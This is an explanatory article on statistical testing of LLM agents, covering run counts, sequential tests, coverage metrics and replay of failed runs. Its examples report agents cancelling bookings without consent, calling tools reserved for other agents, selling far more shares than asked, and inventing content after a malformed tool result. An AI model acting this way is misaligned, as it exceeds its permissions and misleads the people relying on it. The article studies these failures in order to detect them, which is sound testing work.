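Some differences between runs don't matter. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) treats two results as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps use. Abstract states let a test do the same, since two differently worded confirmation questions both lead to CONFIRMATION REQUESTED.

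Small differences can still grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents, in which 12 set-ups each attempted 500 tasks ten times. Each set-up's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 didn't remove the gap.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

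### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a fault occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, so n runs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent cancels one flight in 50 without asking (p = 0.02), the chance that n = 50 runs are all clean is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the tester needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

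| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that every run reaches the state where the fault can occur. Suppose the prefix has four steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8. About 41% of runs (0.8⁴) then reach the state, and a fault that occurs in 2% of those runs appears in about 0.82% of all runs (0.41 × 0.02). The tester needs about 365 runs instead of 149.

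Making the prefix more reliable can therefore save more than making each run cheaper. ChainFuzzer's repaired requests led the agent through the whole chain in 95% of runs, compared with 27% for the first drafts. For a fault that occurs in 2% of the runs that complete the chain, that improvement would cut the number of runs needed from 554 to 157. If the tester has a recorded prefix, starting from it could save even more.

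A test also needs more runs when the judge misses some faults. If the judge detects 80% of real faults, the 2% fault leads to a failed verdict in 1.6% of runs, and the tester needs 186 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one such verdict.

The booking agent's table has 16 pairs of state and input, so running each one 149 times would take 2,384 conversations. Run one after another at a minute each, these would take almost 40 hours. A tester may prefer to use most of the runs on the few pairs where a wrong transition would cancel a flight.

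### What 100 clean runs show

If a test finds no failures, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The tester looks for the largest p that would still produce n clean runs at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean runs, the limit is 2.95%. If the number of runs is fairly large, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same answer, in this case 3%. The 3.6% given earlier for a judge with no false alarms in 100 runs uses a stricter convention that allows a 2.5% chance instead of 5%.

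The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. But based on these 100 runs, an airline that handles 10,000 cancellations a month couldn't rule out that about 300 of them would happen without consent. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 clean runs.

Only runs that reached the state count towards the limit. If 41 of the 100 runs reached the confirmation question and the other 59 were inconclusive, the limit for the confirmation step is 7%.

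### Stopping a test early

A fixed number of runs wastes effort when the answer is obvious after a few. But a tester who planned 100 runs can't stop as soon as the results look good, because that raises the chance of a wrong verdict. A sequential test avoids this problem by setting the stopping rule in advance. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the standard version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to agents.

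Suppose the tester wants to distinguish an agent that passes 95% of runs from one that passes 85%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The test keeps a score that starts at 0:

- After a pass, add ln(0.85 / 0.95) = −0.111.
- After a failure, add ln(0.15 / 0.05) = +1.099.
- At −2.944 or below, stop and accept the 95% rate.
- At +2.944 or above, stop and accept the 85% rate.

The score measures how much better the lower pass rate fits the results so far than the higher one does. The limits on the score come from the permitted error rates, and the lower limit is ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.944.

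After 27 straight passes, the score is −3.00 and the test accepts the higher pass rate. If the first three runs all fail, the score is +3.30 and the test rejects that rate. One failure moves the score about as far as ten passes because failures are three times as likely at the lower pass rate, while passes are only slightly less likely. An agent that fails once needs 37 passes for the test to accept the higher rate, or 38 runs in total.

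By Wald's approximation, this sequential test takes 52 runs on average if the true rate is 95% and 38 if it is 85%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 90. The sequential test takes the most runs, about 70 on average, when the true rate is near 91%, and it is then about equally likely to reach either verdict.

Pass rates like these are more suitable for ordinary task success than for checking that the agent gets consent. An agent that skips the confirmation in 5% of cancellations would probably pass this test, although few airlines would tolerate that. To distinguish a 99.9% pass rate from 99% with the same error rates, the tester needs 326 straight passes.

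Retrying failed tests makes intermittent failures harder to catch. If a release check allows three attempts and accepts any pass, an agent that cancels without asking in 30% of runs would pass the check 97% of the time. For a safety rule, the check has to count every failed attempt, even if a retry passes.

### What AgentAssay measured

AgentAssay can also return an "inconclusive" verdict, which here means there have been too few runs to decide. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate and compares it with the rate the developer requires. Suppose the developer requires 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs and becomes a pass after 200, when the whole interval is above 85%.

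The formulas are standard statistics, so the new evidence comes from the experiments. Bhardwaj compared sequential testing with a fixed 100 runs, using four models and three kinds of task, including customer support. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs.

But every agent passed every run. The number of runs had a standard deviation of zero because each test stopped after the same number of consecutive passes, like the 27 in the example above. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the method accepts an agent that never fails, but not how many runs it needs for an agent that has become worse, or how often it would detect one. A worked example in the paper gives an average of 34 runs for such an agent, but the paper's formula gives about 54.

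Bhardwaj also tested behavioural fingerprints, which summarise each run by features such as its length and the structure of its steps. The fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes according to the results table, although the text also gives 79%. Bhardwaj leaves broader experiments with deliberately introduced regressions for a later version, so it's unclear how well fingerprints distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

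The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. This can reveal faults in past behaviour, but the paper acknowledges that a new version of the agent needs new runs.

Comparing two versions takes more runs than checking one against a fixed requirement, because both pass rates are uncertain. With the same 5% error rates, AgentAssay's formula gives 190 runs of each version to detect a fall in pass rate from 95% to 85%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a typical improvement of two percentage points in a benchmark score takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, while detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

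### When the runs are not independent

All these calculations assume that every run has the same chance of failure and that no run affects another. Repeating one prompt many times can break the first assumption.

Suppose 10% of customers phrase their request in a way that makes the booking agent skip the confirmation 20% of the time, and the agent never skips it for anyone else. Overall, it fails in 2% of conversations. A tester who draws wordings at random from real requests and makes 50 runs gets very different results depending on how many wordings they use:

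| Test | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| One wording, 50 runs | 90% |
| Ten wordings, five runs each | 50% |
| Fifty wordings, one run each | 36% |

Only the last test matches the formula. A tester who uses a single wording will most likely pick one that never triggers the fault, and repeating it more times won't help.

The coding runs show the same effect. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 15.5% on all five of five attempts. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the second figure would be only 0.5%. It was higher because some tasks were consistently easy for the agent and others consistently hard.

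The test set-up can also make runs depend on each other. Bhardwaj points out that some providers store responses and return them for identical requests, so 50 runs might repeat a single answer. If the tester doesn't clear the agent's memory, an early conversation can influence later ones. Model updates matter too. If the model is updated after 60 of 100 clean runs, only the last 40 test the current version, and the upper limit on its failure rate is about 7% instead of 3%.

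Bhardwaj suggests reducing these problems by running the trials in random order, keeping the test period short and varying the random seed and temperature. But changing the temperature changes the agent's behaviour, so a test of the deployed agent should use its usual temperature.

A fuzzer like AFLNet breaks the assumptions by design, because it favours inputs that led to new behaviour. Its failure counts, like those of ChainFuzzer and U-Fuzz, therefore don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, and 100 fuzzed conversations without a failure don't put a 3% upper limit on that rate.

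Selecting sequences because they failed also makes their failure rates look higher than they are. Suppose a fuzzer tries 1,000 different sequences once each, and each has a 1% chance of failing. About ten will fail, and each of those ten will have an observed failure rate of 100%. To measure how often one of them fails, the tester should rerun the same sequence many times and leave the original failure out of the count.

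Even then, the tester knows only the failure rate for that sequence. Suppose customers withdraw their confirmation in time in 0.5% of conversations, and the agent cancels anyway in 20% of those. The fault then affects 0.1% of all conversations. The tester can measure the 20% by running tests, but the 0.5% has to come from records of real use.

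## What does coverage mean for an agent's states and transitions?

Coverage is the share of a stated list of targets that a test suite has exercised, whereas repeating a test measures how often a fault occurs in one situation. For an agent, the targets can be lines of code, tools, states, transitions, pairs of state and input, or requirements, and a suite can score 100% on one of these lists and 33% on another. Coverage can also differ between runs of the same suite, because an agent's outputs vary and a test may trigger a transition in some runs but not in others.

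### Why code coverage reveals little

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. In the booking agent, the part of the runtime that carries out a tool call might look like this:

```
call = model_output.tool_call
tool = tools[call.name]
result = tool(call.arguments)
```

The same three lines run whether the agent cancels a flight after the customer says yes or without asking her, so a single correct cancellation covers all three. If the developer moves the guard into the runtime, as a line that refuses a cancel call without a recorded yes, the refusal becomes a branch, and code coverage can show whether any test triggered it.

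Code coverage is more useful for finding faults in the runtime itself. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for ten popular open-source agents, with separate figures for code that depends on the model's output, such as tool-call parsers. On average, the developers' tests executed 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in this code, compared with 49% and 37% for the whole projects, so the model-dependent code wasn't clearly worse tested than the rest.

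A test can execute a line without detecting a mistake in it. When Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the model-dependent code, the existing tests caught only 34% of them on average. The tests for one agent, Kimi Code, executed 93% of the lines in this code but still missed 29% of the planted faults. The researchers also built a tool that generates tests for this code, and its tests exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

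Kohl and colleagues include code coverage in the automated pipeline that runs their partly scripted tests. A suite that scripted every model output could execute every line of code without running the model.

### Five ways to count the same tests

The booking agent has four tools (two lookups, `cancel_reservation` and `transfer_to_human_agents`), four states, four specified transitions and 16 pairs of state and input. A tester could also list six requirements and count each one as covered when a test creates the situation it applies to:

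- If the reservation belongs to someone else, the agent refuses.
- If the customer gives no reason for cancelling, the agent asks for one.
- If the request is complete, the agent states what it will cancel and asks for a yes.
- If the customer withdraws, the agent leaves the booking alone.
- If the reservation doesn't qualify for cancellation, the agent refuses.
- If the agent has no tool for the request, it transfers the customer to a person.

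The table compares three suites, assuming the agent always responds correctly. The first is one ordinary cancellation. The second sends all four kinds of message in all four states, always about the same valid reservation. The third has four conversations, in which a customer names someone else's reservation, gives no reason, asks to cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify, or makes a claim for a damaged suitcase.

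| Targets | One cancellation | All 16 pairs | Four awkward requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| States | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Transitions | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| Pairs of state and input | 19% | 100% | 13% |
| Requirements | 17% | 33% | 67% |

Tool coverage doesn't distinguish the suites. The second suite covers three lists completely but only a third of the requirements, because its customer never asks for anything she isn't entitled to. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (2026) had language models generate tests from state models. It counts a suite as successful if the tests cover at least 70% of the transitions or 85% of the states, and one ordinary cancellation would meet both thresholds.

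None of these suites would find the fault in the running example, because the customer's question about her refund is not one of the four kinds of message. If the tester adds it as a fifth kind, the table of pairs grows from 16 to 20, and the second suite's score drops from 100% to 80% although the tests haven't changed.

The list of transitions also contains only permitted ones. Testers need a separate list of forbidden transitions, such as the jump from IDENTIFIED to CANCELLED, to check whether the suite tests for them.

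### Coverage of a graph of agents and tools

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, include forbidden actions among their targets. Their method is for systems in which several agents have different tools and can hand a conversation to one another. It works as follows:

1. A program loads the system's source code and builds a graph of its agents, the tools each agent may use, the tools each agent may not use, and the possible handovers, called delegations.
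2. Every reachable agent and every connection from one becomes a target.
3. For each target, a language model writes a user message that should trigger it without naming the tool or agent.
4. The system answers the message, and a program checks the trace for the target. If it is missing, the language model sees what happened and tries again, up to five attempts in total.

One example is an airline system with a triage agent, an agent for general questions and a seat-booking agent. Each of its two tools belongs to one agent and is off limits to the other two, which gives two allowed and four restricted agent-tool pairs. Adding the three agents and four delegations gives 13 targets.

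The paper defines a criterion for each kind of target and applies them to ten systems built with OpenAI's software kit for agents:

| Criterion | Targets | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reachable agent appears in a run | 49 | Not in the results table |
| Each agent calls each tool it may use | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Each restriction on a tool comes under test | 248 | 23 attempted restricted calls (9%) |
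| Each delegation takes place | 41 | 31 (76%) |

These figures come from the results table, but the abstract gives 54 of 75 for allowed tools and 36 of 48 for delegations. The table is more credible because its rows add up and only its numbers fit the total of 403 targets, which the abstract also states.

Not all the missed targets show a weakness in the tests. Eleven of the 20 missed tool targets belong to one investment system. Many of those eleven were handovers that appear as tools in the code but that the test set-up couldn't call as functions, so no user message could have covered them. Other missed targets were two handovers away from the first agent, or involved two specialists with overlapping roles.

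A hit on a restricted tool is a problem, because it means an agent tried to use a tool it shouldn't. A stand-in for the tool recorded the attempt and returned a refusal. Six of the ten systems had at least one such attempt. In one, a request for a complete financial answer led a planning agent to call tools reserved for a verifying agent.

The other 225 restricted pairs are harder to interpret. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definition requires explicit evidence that a test exercised the restriction, such as a refusal, but the results table counts only attempted calls. A missing attempt could therefore mean that the agent resisted or that the test never exercised the restriction. In the airline system, for example, requests to change a seat went to the seat-booking agent, so the agent for general questions may never have had to decide whether to use the seat tool.

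The 9% also depends on how the restrictions are counted. In all ten systems, every combination of agent and tool is either allowed or restricted, so the number of restrictions grows quickly with the size of the system. The largest system, with 12 agents and 12 tools, has 132 of the 248 restricted pairs but only six of the 23 attempts. Without it, the rate would be 15%.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once and used gpt-4.1-mini both to write the messages and to power the agents. They present the results as evidence that the method is feasible, not as an estimate for other systems. The whole evaluation took almost 11 hours and 3,637 model calls.

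They also tried two faulty tool results in the airline system, an error and a malformed answer. A test passed if the agent called the tool, the run didn't crash, and the agent wrote a real reply without copying the raw error. All four tests passed, but after the malformed result the agent sometimes made up plausible content, and the test accepted it. Full structural coverage would have the same limit, because it shows that a tool call happened but not that the agent used the result correctly.

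### A score that depends on a chosen constant

A complete list of an agent's states may be impossible to write, because conversations can differ without end. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay therefore calculates state coverage without one:

C = 1 − e^(−n/λ)

Here n is the number of distinct abstract states the runs visited, and λ is the number the tester expects for that kind of agent. Bhardwaj says λ should be calibrated empirically. The same runs, visiting 50 states, score 0.63 if λ is 50 but 0.39 if λ is 100.

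The abstraction also affects the score. With λ = 4, a suite that visits all four of the booking agent's states scores 0.63, the maximum for four states. If the tester counts three wordings of the confirmation question as three separate states, the same suite visits six states and scores 0.78.

The choice of λ can change a release decision. AgentAssay takes the geometric mean of the state score and the scores for tools, decision paths, boundary values and language models, and it refers a release to a person if the result is below a chosen minimum. If the other four scores are all 1, the overall score for fifty states is 0.91 with λ = 50 and 0.83 with λ = 100. With a minimum of 0.85, a person would therefore review the release if λ were 100 but not if it were 50.

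Testers can use the score to compare two suites if the abstraction and λ stay the same, but counting the visited states would give the same ranking. Listing those states would also show testers what is missing.

### Coverage of written instructions

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measures how many written instructions a set of tasks tests. The instructions come from installable skills. A language model rewrites each one in the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)", and people check and correct the result.

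For example, one instruction tells the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. A run covers this instruction only if the agent adds such values. The verdict is then "pass" if the agent used formulas and "fail" if it calculated the values elsewhere. A failure still counts as coverage because the run tested the instruction.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the runs. To validate it, two people labelled 359 pairs of instruction and run independently, and Tan and colleagues compared the labels:

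| | Two people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the run covered the instruction | 98.1% | 88.6% |
| The same, corrected for chance (Cohen's κ) | 0.961 | 0.770 |
| Agreement on not covered, pass or fail | 95.5% | 81.9% |

Tan and colleagues then applied the judge to 87 tasks with 202 associated skills, using five combinations of agent and model and three runs per task. On average, the runs covered between 38.7% and 45.5% of the instructions. The agent that solved the fewest tasks (33%) and the one that solved the most (53%) each covered about 44%. Solving a task is therefore a poor sign that a run has tested the skill.

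The ranking of the five combinations is uncertain because their coverage differs by less than seven percentage points, while the judge disagreed with people in 11% of cases. The validation sample also came from only one combination. The conclusion that the tasks leave many instructions untested is more reliable, although the exact share could change.

Whether a test covers a prohibition depends on how the condition is worded. "When the customer has not agreed, the agent shall not cancel" applies from the first message of every conversation, so any test would cover it. "When the customer asks about a refund but not a cancellation, the agent shall not cancel" requires a test in which the customer asks about a refund but not a cancellation.

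Someone also has to think of the prohibition first. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derived safety rules from existing agent benchmarks and then generated more tests. As the number of tests grew, they kept revealing unsafe patterns that the rules didn't cover.

### Estimating what the next run might show

Without a complete list of targets, a tester can't calculate what share remains uncovered. For example, AgentEval reports 46 distinct boundaries for the airline agent, but the total number is unknown. The tester can still estimate the chance that the next run will show something new.

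*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology for estimating how much remains unseen. If many species in a biologist's sample of rainforest insects appear only once, she has probably missed many others. In testing, each run corresponds to an insect and each behaviour to a species.

Suppose a tester runs 200 conversations based on a random sample of real requests, and three of them contain a transition that appears in no other conversation. If one of these three had come last, it would have shown something new. None of the other 197 would have. The order was random, so the estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new transition is 3/200, or 1.5%. When each run has exactly one label, this is the Good-Turing estimate:

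U = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. A new transition may be harmless. But an unsafe transition that hasn't occurred yet would also be new, so, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the estimate can serve as an upper limit on the chance of a first error.

Böhme demonstrates this with the fuzzer AFL, run on an image-processing library. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths through the program had been taken exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. A tester could use these figures to decide whether to run AFL for another day.

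A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of behaviours as roughly

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

where d is the number of distinct behaviours seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. AgentAssay uses it for path coverage. If a tester has seen 20 paths, six of them once and three of them twice, the estimated total is 26 and coverage is 77%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimated total rises to about 29 and coverage falls to 72%. The fall is useful information, because it shows that the earlier estimate was too optimistic.

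These estimates need many runs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any distribution. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √( ln(4/γ) / n )

At 95% confidence, the worst-case margin of error is 52 percentage points after 100 runs and 5 points after 10,000. The error is usually much smaller, but an estimate of 1.5% from 200 conversations is still rough.

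### A version for agents

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure the tester hasn't seen before. Known kinds of failure don't count, because the developer can fix them or plan for them. The limit stays valid even if the tester checks it after every run and stops as soon as it is low enough.

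The method resembles a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least u. In a simplified version, the tester starts with a capital of 1. Each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the capital by 1 + u, and each run with one multiplies it by u. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore reject the claim if the capital reaches 20. For u = 3%, this takes 102 runs in a row without a new kind of failure.

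The full method combines many bet sizes and starting points so that failures found early in testing don't weaken the result indefinitely. On recorded sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter limits than methods based on Good-Turing.

### What adaptive tests break

All these estimates assume that the tester draws each run independently from the same distribution. They apply to customers only if that distribution is the distribution of real requests. Böhme's claims about a fuzzer hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If no simulated customer ever withdraws a confirmation, neither kind of estimate includes what the agent would do if a real customer did.

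Adaptive fuzzers such as AFL also break the assumption of independence. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well on six programs and improved as the fuzzer ran longer, but they could miss sudden progress. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, the forecast for code coverage five minutes later was 72%, but the actual figure was 83%. A tester with 50 agent conversations has far less data than a fuzzer with millions of inputs. Even for ordinary programs, the reliability of such estimators still needs study, according to *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025).

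The assumption fails badly for AgentEval's boundary tests, which are designed to differ from one another. If most of them produced a transition that no other test did, the Good-Turing estimate would be close to 100%. That would reflect the variety of the tests, not the chance that a customer sees a new transition. Li and colleagues extend their method to tasks that the tester chooses adaptively, but the tester has to know how the choice differs from real use.

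Labelling errors also inflate the estimate. If a language model mistakenly adds a new label in 2% of conversations, the estimate never falls much below 2%, even when the agent does nothing new.

### When a transition occurs in only some runs

In ordinary software, a test that covers a transition once usually covers it every time, but with an agent, "covered" may mean only that the transition happened at least once. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's procedure makes up to five attempts and stops at the first success. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of triggering a delegation, the procedure would report it as covered 67% of the time. A developer who later reran the successful message might not see the delegation again.

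Average coverage across runs can be lower than the share of instructions that at least one run covers. If only one of three runs covers an instruction, that instruction counts fully toward the share, but its average coverage is 33%. Tan and colleagues report averages, so the share may be higher than their figures.

A coverage report for an agent should therefore give the frequency of each target as well as its presence. An invented report for the booking agent might look like this:

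| Pair under test | Runs | Reached the state | Correct response | Cancelled without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm in CONFIRMATION REQUESTED | 50 | 47 | 46 | 0 |
| Withdraw in CONFIRMATION REQUESTED | 50 | 44 | 43 | 1 |
| Confirm in IDENTIFIED | 50 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

A report that recorded only whether each pair occurred would mark all three as covered. The frequencies also show that the agent once cancelled after a withdrawal, and that the last pair has had little testing. By the formula for clean runs, 12 correct responses are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

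## How can a failure seen once be reproduced?

In the invented coverage report, the booking agent cancelled a flight once in 44 runs after the customer had withdrawn her request. If that is the true rate, ten reruns have a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong. A developer therefore needs a record of the failed run, which can serve three aims:

- reconstructing the run, to find out how the agent came to cancel
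- checking whether changed code avoids the failure
- estimating how often the live agent would fail again

All three use replay, which means running a recorded execution again while taking some or all model and tool outputs from the record. If every output comes from the record, the agent cancels every time, which helps a developer trace the cause but is useless for estimating a failure rate. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes exact replay, in which every step is identical, from replay that only has to produce each outcome as often as the original situation would. The second kind is enough for estimating a failure rate, but reconstructing a run requires exact replay.

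### What to record

| Item | To reconstruct the run | To test changed code | To estimate the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs and tool results | All of them | Those that the test won't produce live | Those before the restart point |
| Outside state, such as databases and memory | Only to inspect it | A copy for every tool that runs live | A copy to restore before each run |
| Clock | Every time the runtime read it | The same, plus a fixed time for live tools | The time at the restart point |
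| Random generators | Seed and position | Seed and position | Seed and position, then new random numbers in each run |
| Event order | The whole run | Up to the first live step | Up to the restart point |
| Versions | Runtime and tools | Everything except the change | Everything, above all the model |

The clock can change the result of a replay. For example, if the airline allows free cancellation only within a day of booking, a live tool that originally accepted the cancellation would reject it when a test replays the conversation a week later.

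Restoring a random number generator's seed is not enough to reproduce a run, because the next number also depends on how many numbers the run has already used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each state into five processes that started from the correct seed. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving and restoring the generator's position removed every difference. Comparing only the copies with one another would have missed the problem, as would comparing only the final scores, which matched every time. A fixed script chose the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model would have reacted to the differences.

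### Full replay and cut-point replay

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for the first two aims. The developer marks the agent's boundaries, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. Whenever a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It also numbers the crossings, so the second model call is labelled `agent[2]`.

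In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, and only the ordinary code between the boundaries runs. In cut-point replay, the developer chooses which crossings run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the recorded outputs for the rest.

Suppose the developer fixes the booking agent by making `cancel_reservation` refuse a call when the customer has not confirmed. A cut-point test of this fix could work as follows:

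1. Chronicle serves the recorded model outputs, including the wrong cancel call.
2. The new `cancel_reservation` runs live on a test database.
3. The test passes if the function refuses the call and the reservation stays active.

The model might not repeat its mistake in a hundred live conversations, but this test presents the mistake to the guard on every run. A test that replayed recorded responses at every boundary would never run the new function, so it would return the recorded "success" and fail whether or not the guard existed.

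Chawla and Koul tried both kinds of test on six small agents, each with one recorded failure. In one failure, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. For all six agents, the cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the fix and a harmless edit. The tests that served everything from the record failed all three versions. Full replay also gave identical results in 20 repetitions. But the tests used fixed scripts instead of models, so the repetitions check only the replay mechanism, not whether the method works with a live model.

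The researchers then planted 192 small faults in the fixed tools:

| Result of the cut-point tests | Faults |
|---|---|
| Caught | 51 |
| Missed, because the fault made no difference on the recorded input | 110 |
| Missed, because the fault changed only details that the test ignored | 31 |

Of the 110 faults, none that the tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through. The tests that served everything from the record caught no faults. For example, if a fault raised the limit on a sale from $2,000 to $20,000, the $190,000 sale would still exceed it. Each recording tests only one input, so a developer needs other tests for values near the limit.

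The evidence also comes from only six failures, and Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, the fixes and the tests themselves. Each run has only three steps, with no loops, retries or cooperating agents.

### When a recorded answer no longer fits

Cut-point replay works only if the recorded answers still fit the questions the agent asks after the code changes. Suppose that in the failed run the agent asked "Shall I cancel reservation 501?", the customer said "No", and the agent cancelled anyway. The developer rewrites the prompt, then runs the model live with the customer's recorded replies. If the agent now asks "Would you like to keep reservation 501?", the recorded "No" tells it to cancel. If it does, the test reports the old failure even though the agent understood the answer.

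Chronicle's built-in check would not detect this, because it counts how often each boundary occurs and the conversation still has one question and one reply. Chawla and Koul point out that the check also misses reordered steps.

SymTrace, a replay tool for multi-agent systems presented in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter check. It records each answer with the complete request, including the earlier messages, the model's settings and the tool's arguments. During replay, it compares every new request with the recorded one and stops at the first mismatch. This would catch the reversed question, but it would also stop if the new prompt only added "please".

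A tester can instead run everything live from the first changed request onward, with a simulated customer instructed to refuse. The test then fits the new question, but its results vary, so it needs repeated runs.

Recorded tool results cause a different problem when the original call changed something. Suppose the customer had cancelled another reservation, 502, earlier in the conversation. The replay returns the recorded "success", but the test database still lists 502 as active. If the agent looks it up during the live part, it finds a contradiction that didn't exist in the original run. Luan and colleagues therefore require the tester to restore the outside state or repeat the earlier change in a safe copy.

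### How closely must a replay match?

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the apparent success of a replay depends on what the tester compares. They re-executed the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of AppWorld runs, without calling a model. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated phone, email, music and payment apps.

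They replayed each run under two settings. In the first, they used the settings declared for the original run, with one random seed at the start. In the second, they also reset the random generator to that seed before each interaction. Two attempts per setting made 284 in total. A run counted as reproduced only if both attempts matched the original:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
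|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and the benchmark's verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

By the strictest standard, resetting the generator reproduced 26 more runs than replaying under the declared settings. Most of that gap came from harmless differences in the text. AppWorld picks the expiry time of a login token at random, and in 25 runs the replay under the declared settings printed a different expiry time from the original. The procedure stopped at the first difference in the text, so it rejected these runs before they had finished.

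Liu and Lu then let the rest of the recorded code run. In 24 of the 25 runs, the database changes and the verdict matched the original, which raised the total from 42 to 66. The other run didn't finish within the time limit. With the generator reset, two rejected runs differed only in the wording of an error message, which raised the total for that setup from 68 to 70. The gap between the two totals shrank from 26 to four.

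The last four were real differences. The printed output and the verdict matched, but the phone app's database contained different rows, including different password reset codes.

A looser comparison can miss differences that matter. The recorded code ignores a changed expiry time, but a live agent reads the text and might act on it. A replay can also match in every respect the tester compared and still behave differently later. In one run that met the strictest standard under both settings, the agent had logged in 20 times. The replay created 20 different login tokens under the declared settings, but with the generator reset it created the same token each time, as in the original logs. Liu and Lu added code that logged out with the latest token and then used the first one. The first token still worked under the declared settings, but with the generator reset the app rejected it, because logging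 out had invalidated the only token.

A developer who wants to continue from a replayed state should therefore compare whatever the next steps depend on, such as valid logins. The counts apply to one old version of AppWorld and one family of runs. Liu and Lu found no such differences in 12 runs from another benchmark.

### Rerunning from a chosen step

A tester can estimate how often the agent would fail again by restoring a recorded state and letting the agent continue live from there many times. The result depends on which state is restored. Runs that start just after the customer's refusal measure how often the agent cancels despite a refusal, while runs that start after the cancel call always fail because the reservation is already gone.

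*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this dependence to look for the step that caused a failure. The tool keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, lets the model decide that step again, and runs the rest live several times. It repeats this for each step and calculates how much the failure rate changes, with a confidence interval.

An early step can look important only because rerunning it also reruns every step after it. Rerunning the booking agent from its first lookup would usually avoid the wrong cancellation, even if the lookup was harmless. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. For the booking agent, this is the cancel call, since rewriting the final reply can't restore the reservation.

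Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes. In one of them, a failure required two steps to go wrong together. A version of the method that divides the blame gave the two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, when the correct share was 0.455 each. The demonstrations used simulated tools, so they don't show how well the method works on real agents.

According to Shah, the tool also reports an action-match rate, which is how often the replayed model repeats its recorded action. This would help a tester judge whether the restored state behaves like the original. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper gives no figure for this rate.

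Luan and colleagues did measure how often a failure came back. They collected 536 failed runs on web tasks, using three agent frameworks and one model at temperature 0. For each failure, they compared three complete reruns with three SymTrace replays that served the steps before the failure from the record and ran the rest live:

| | Complete rerun | Replay up to the failing step |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of attempts with the same failure | 68.0% | 80.8% |
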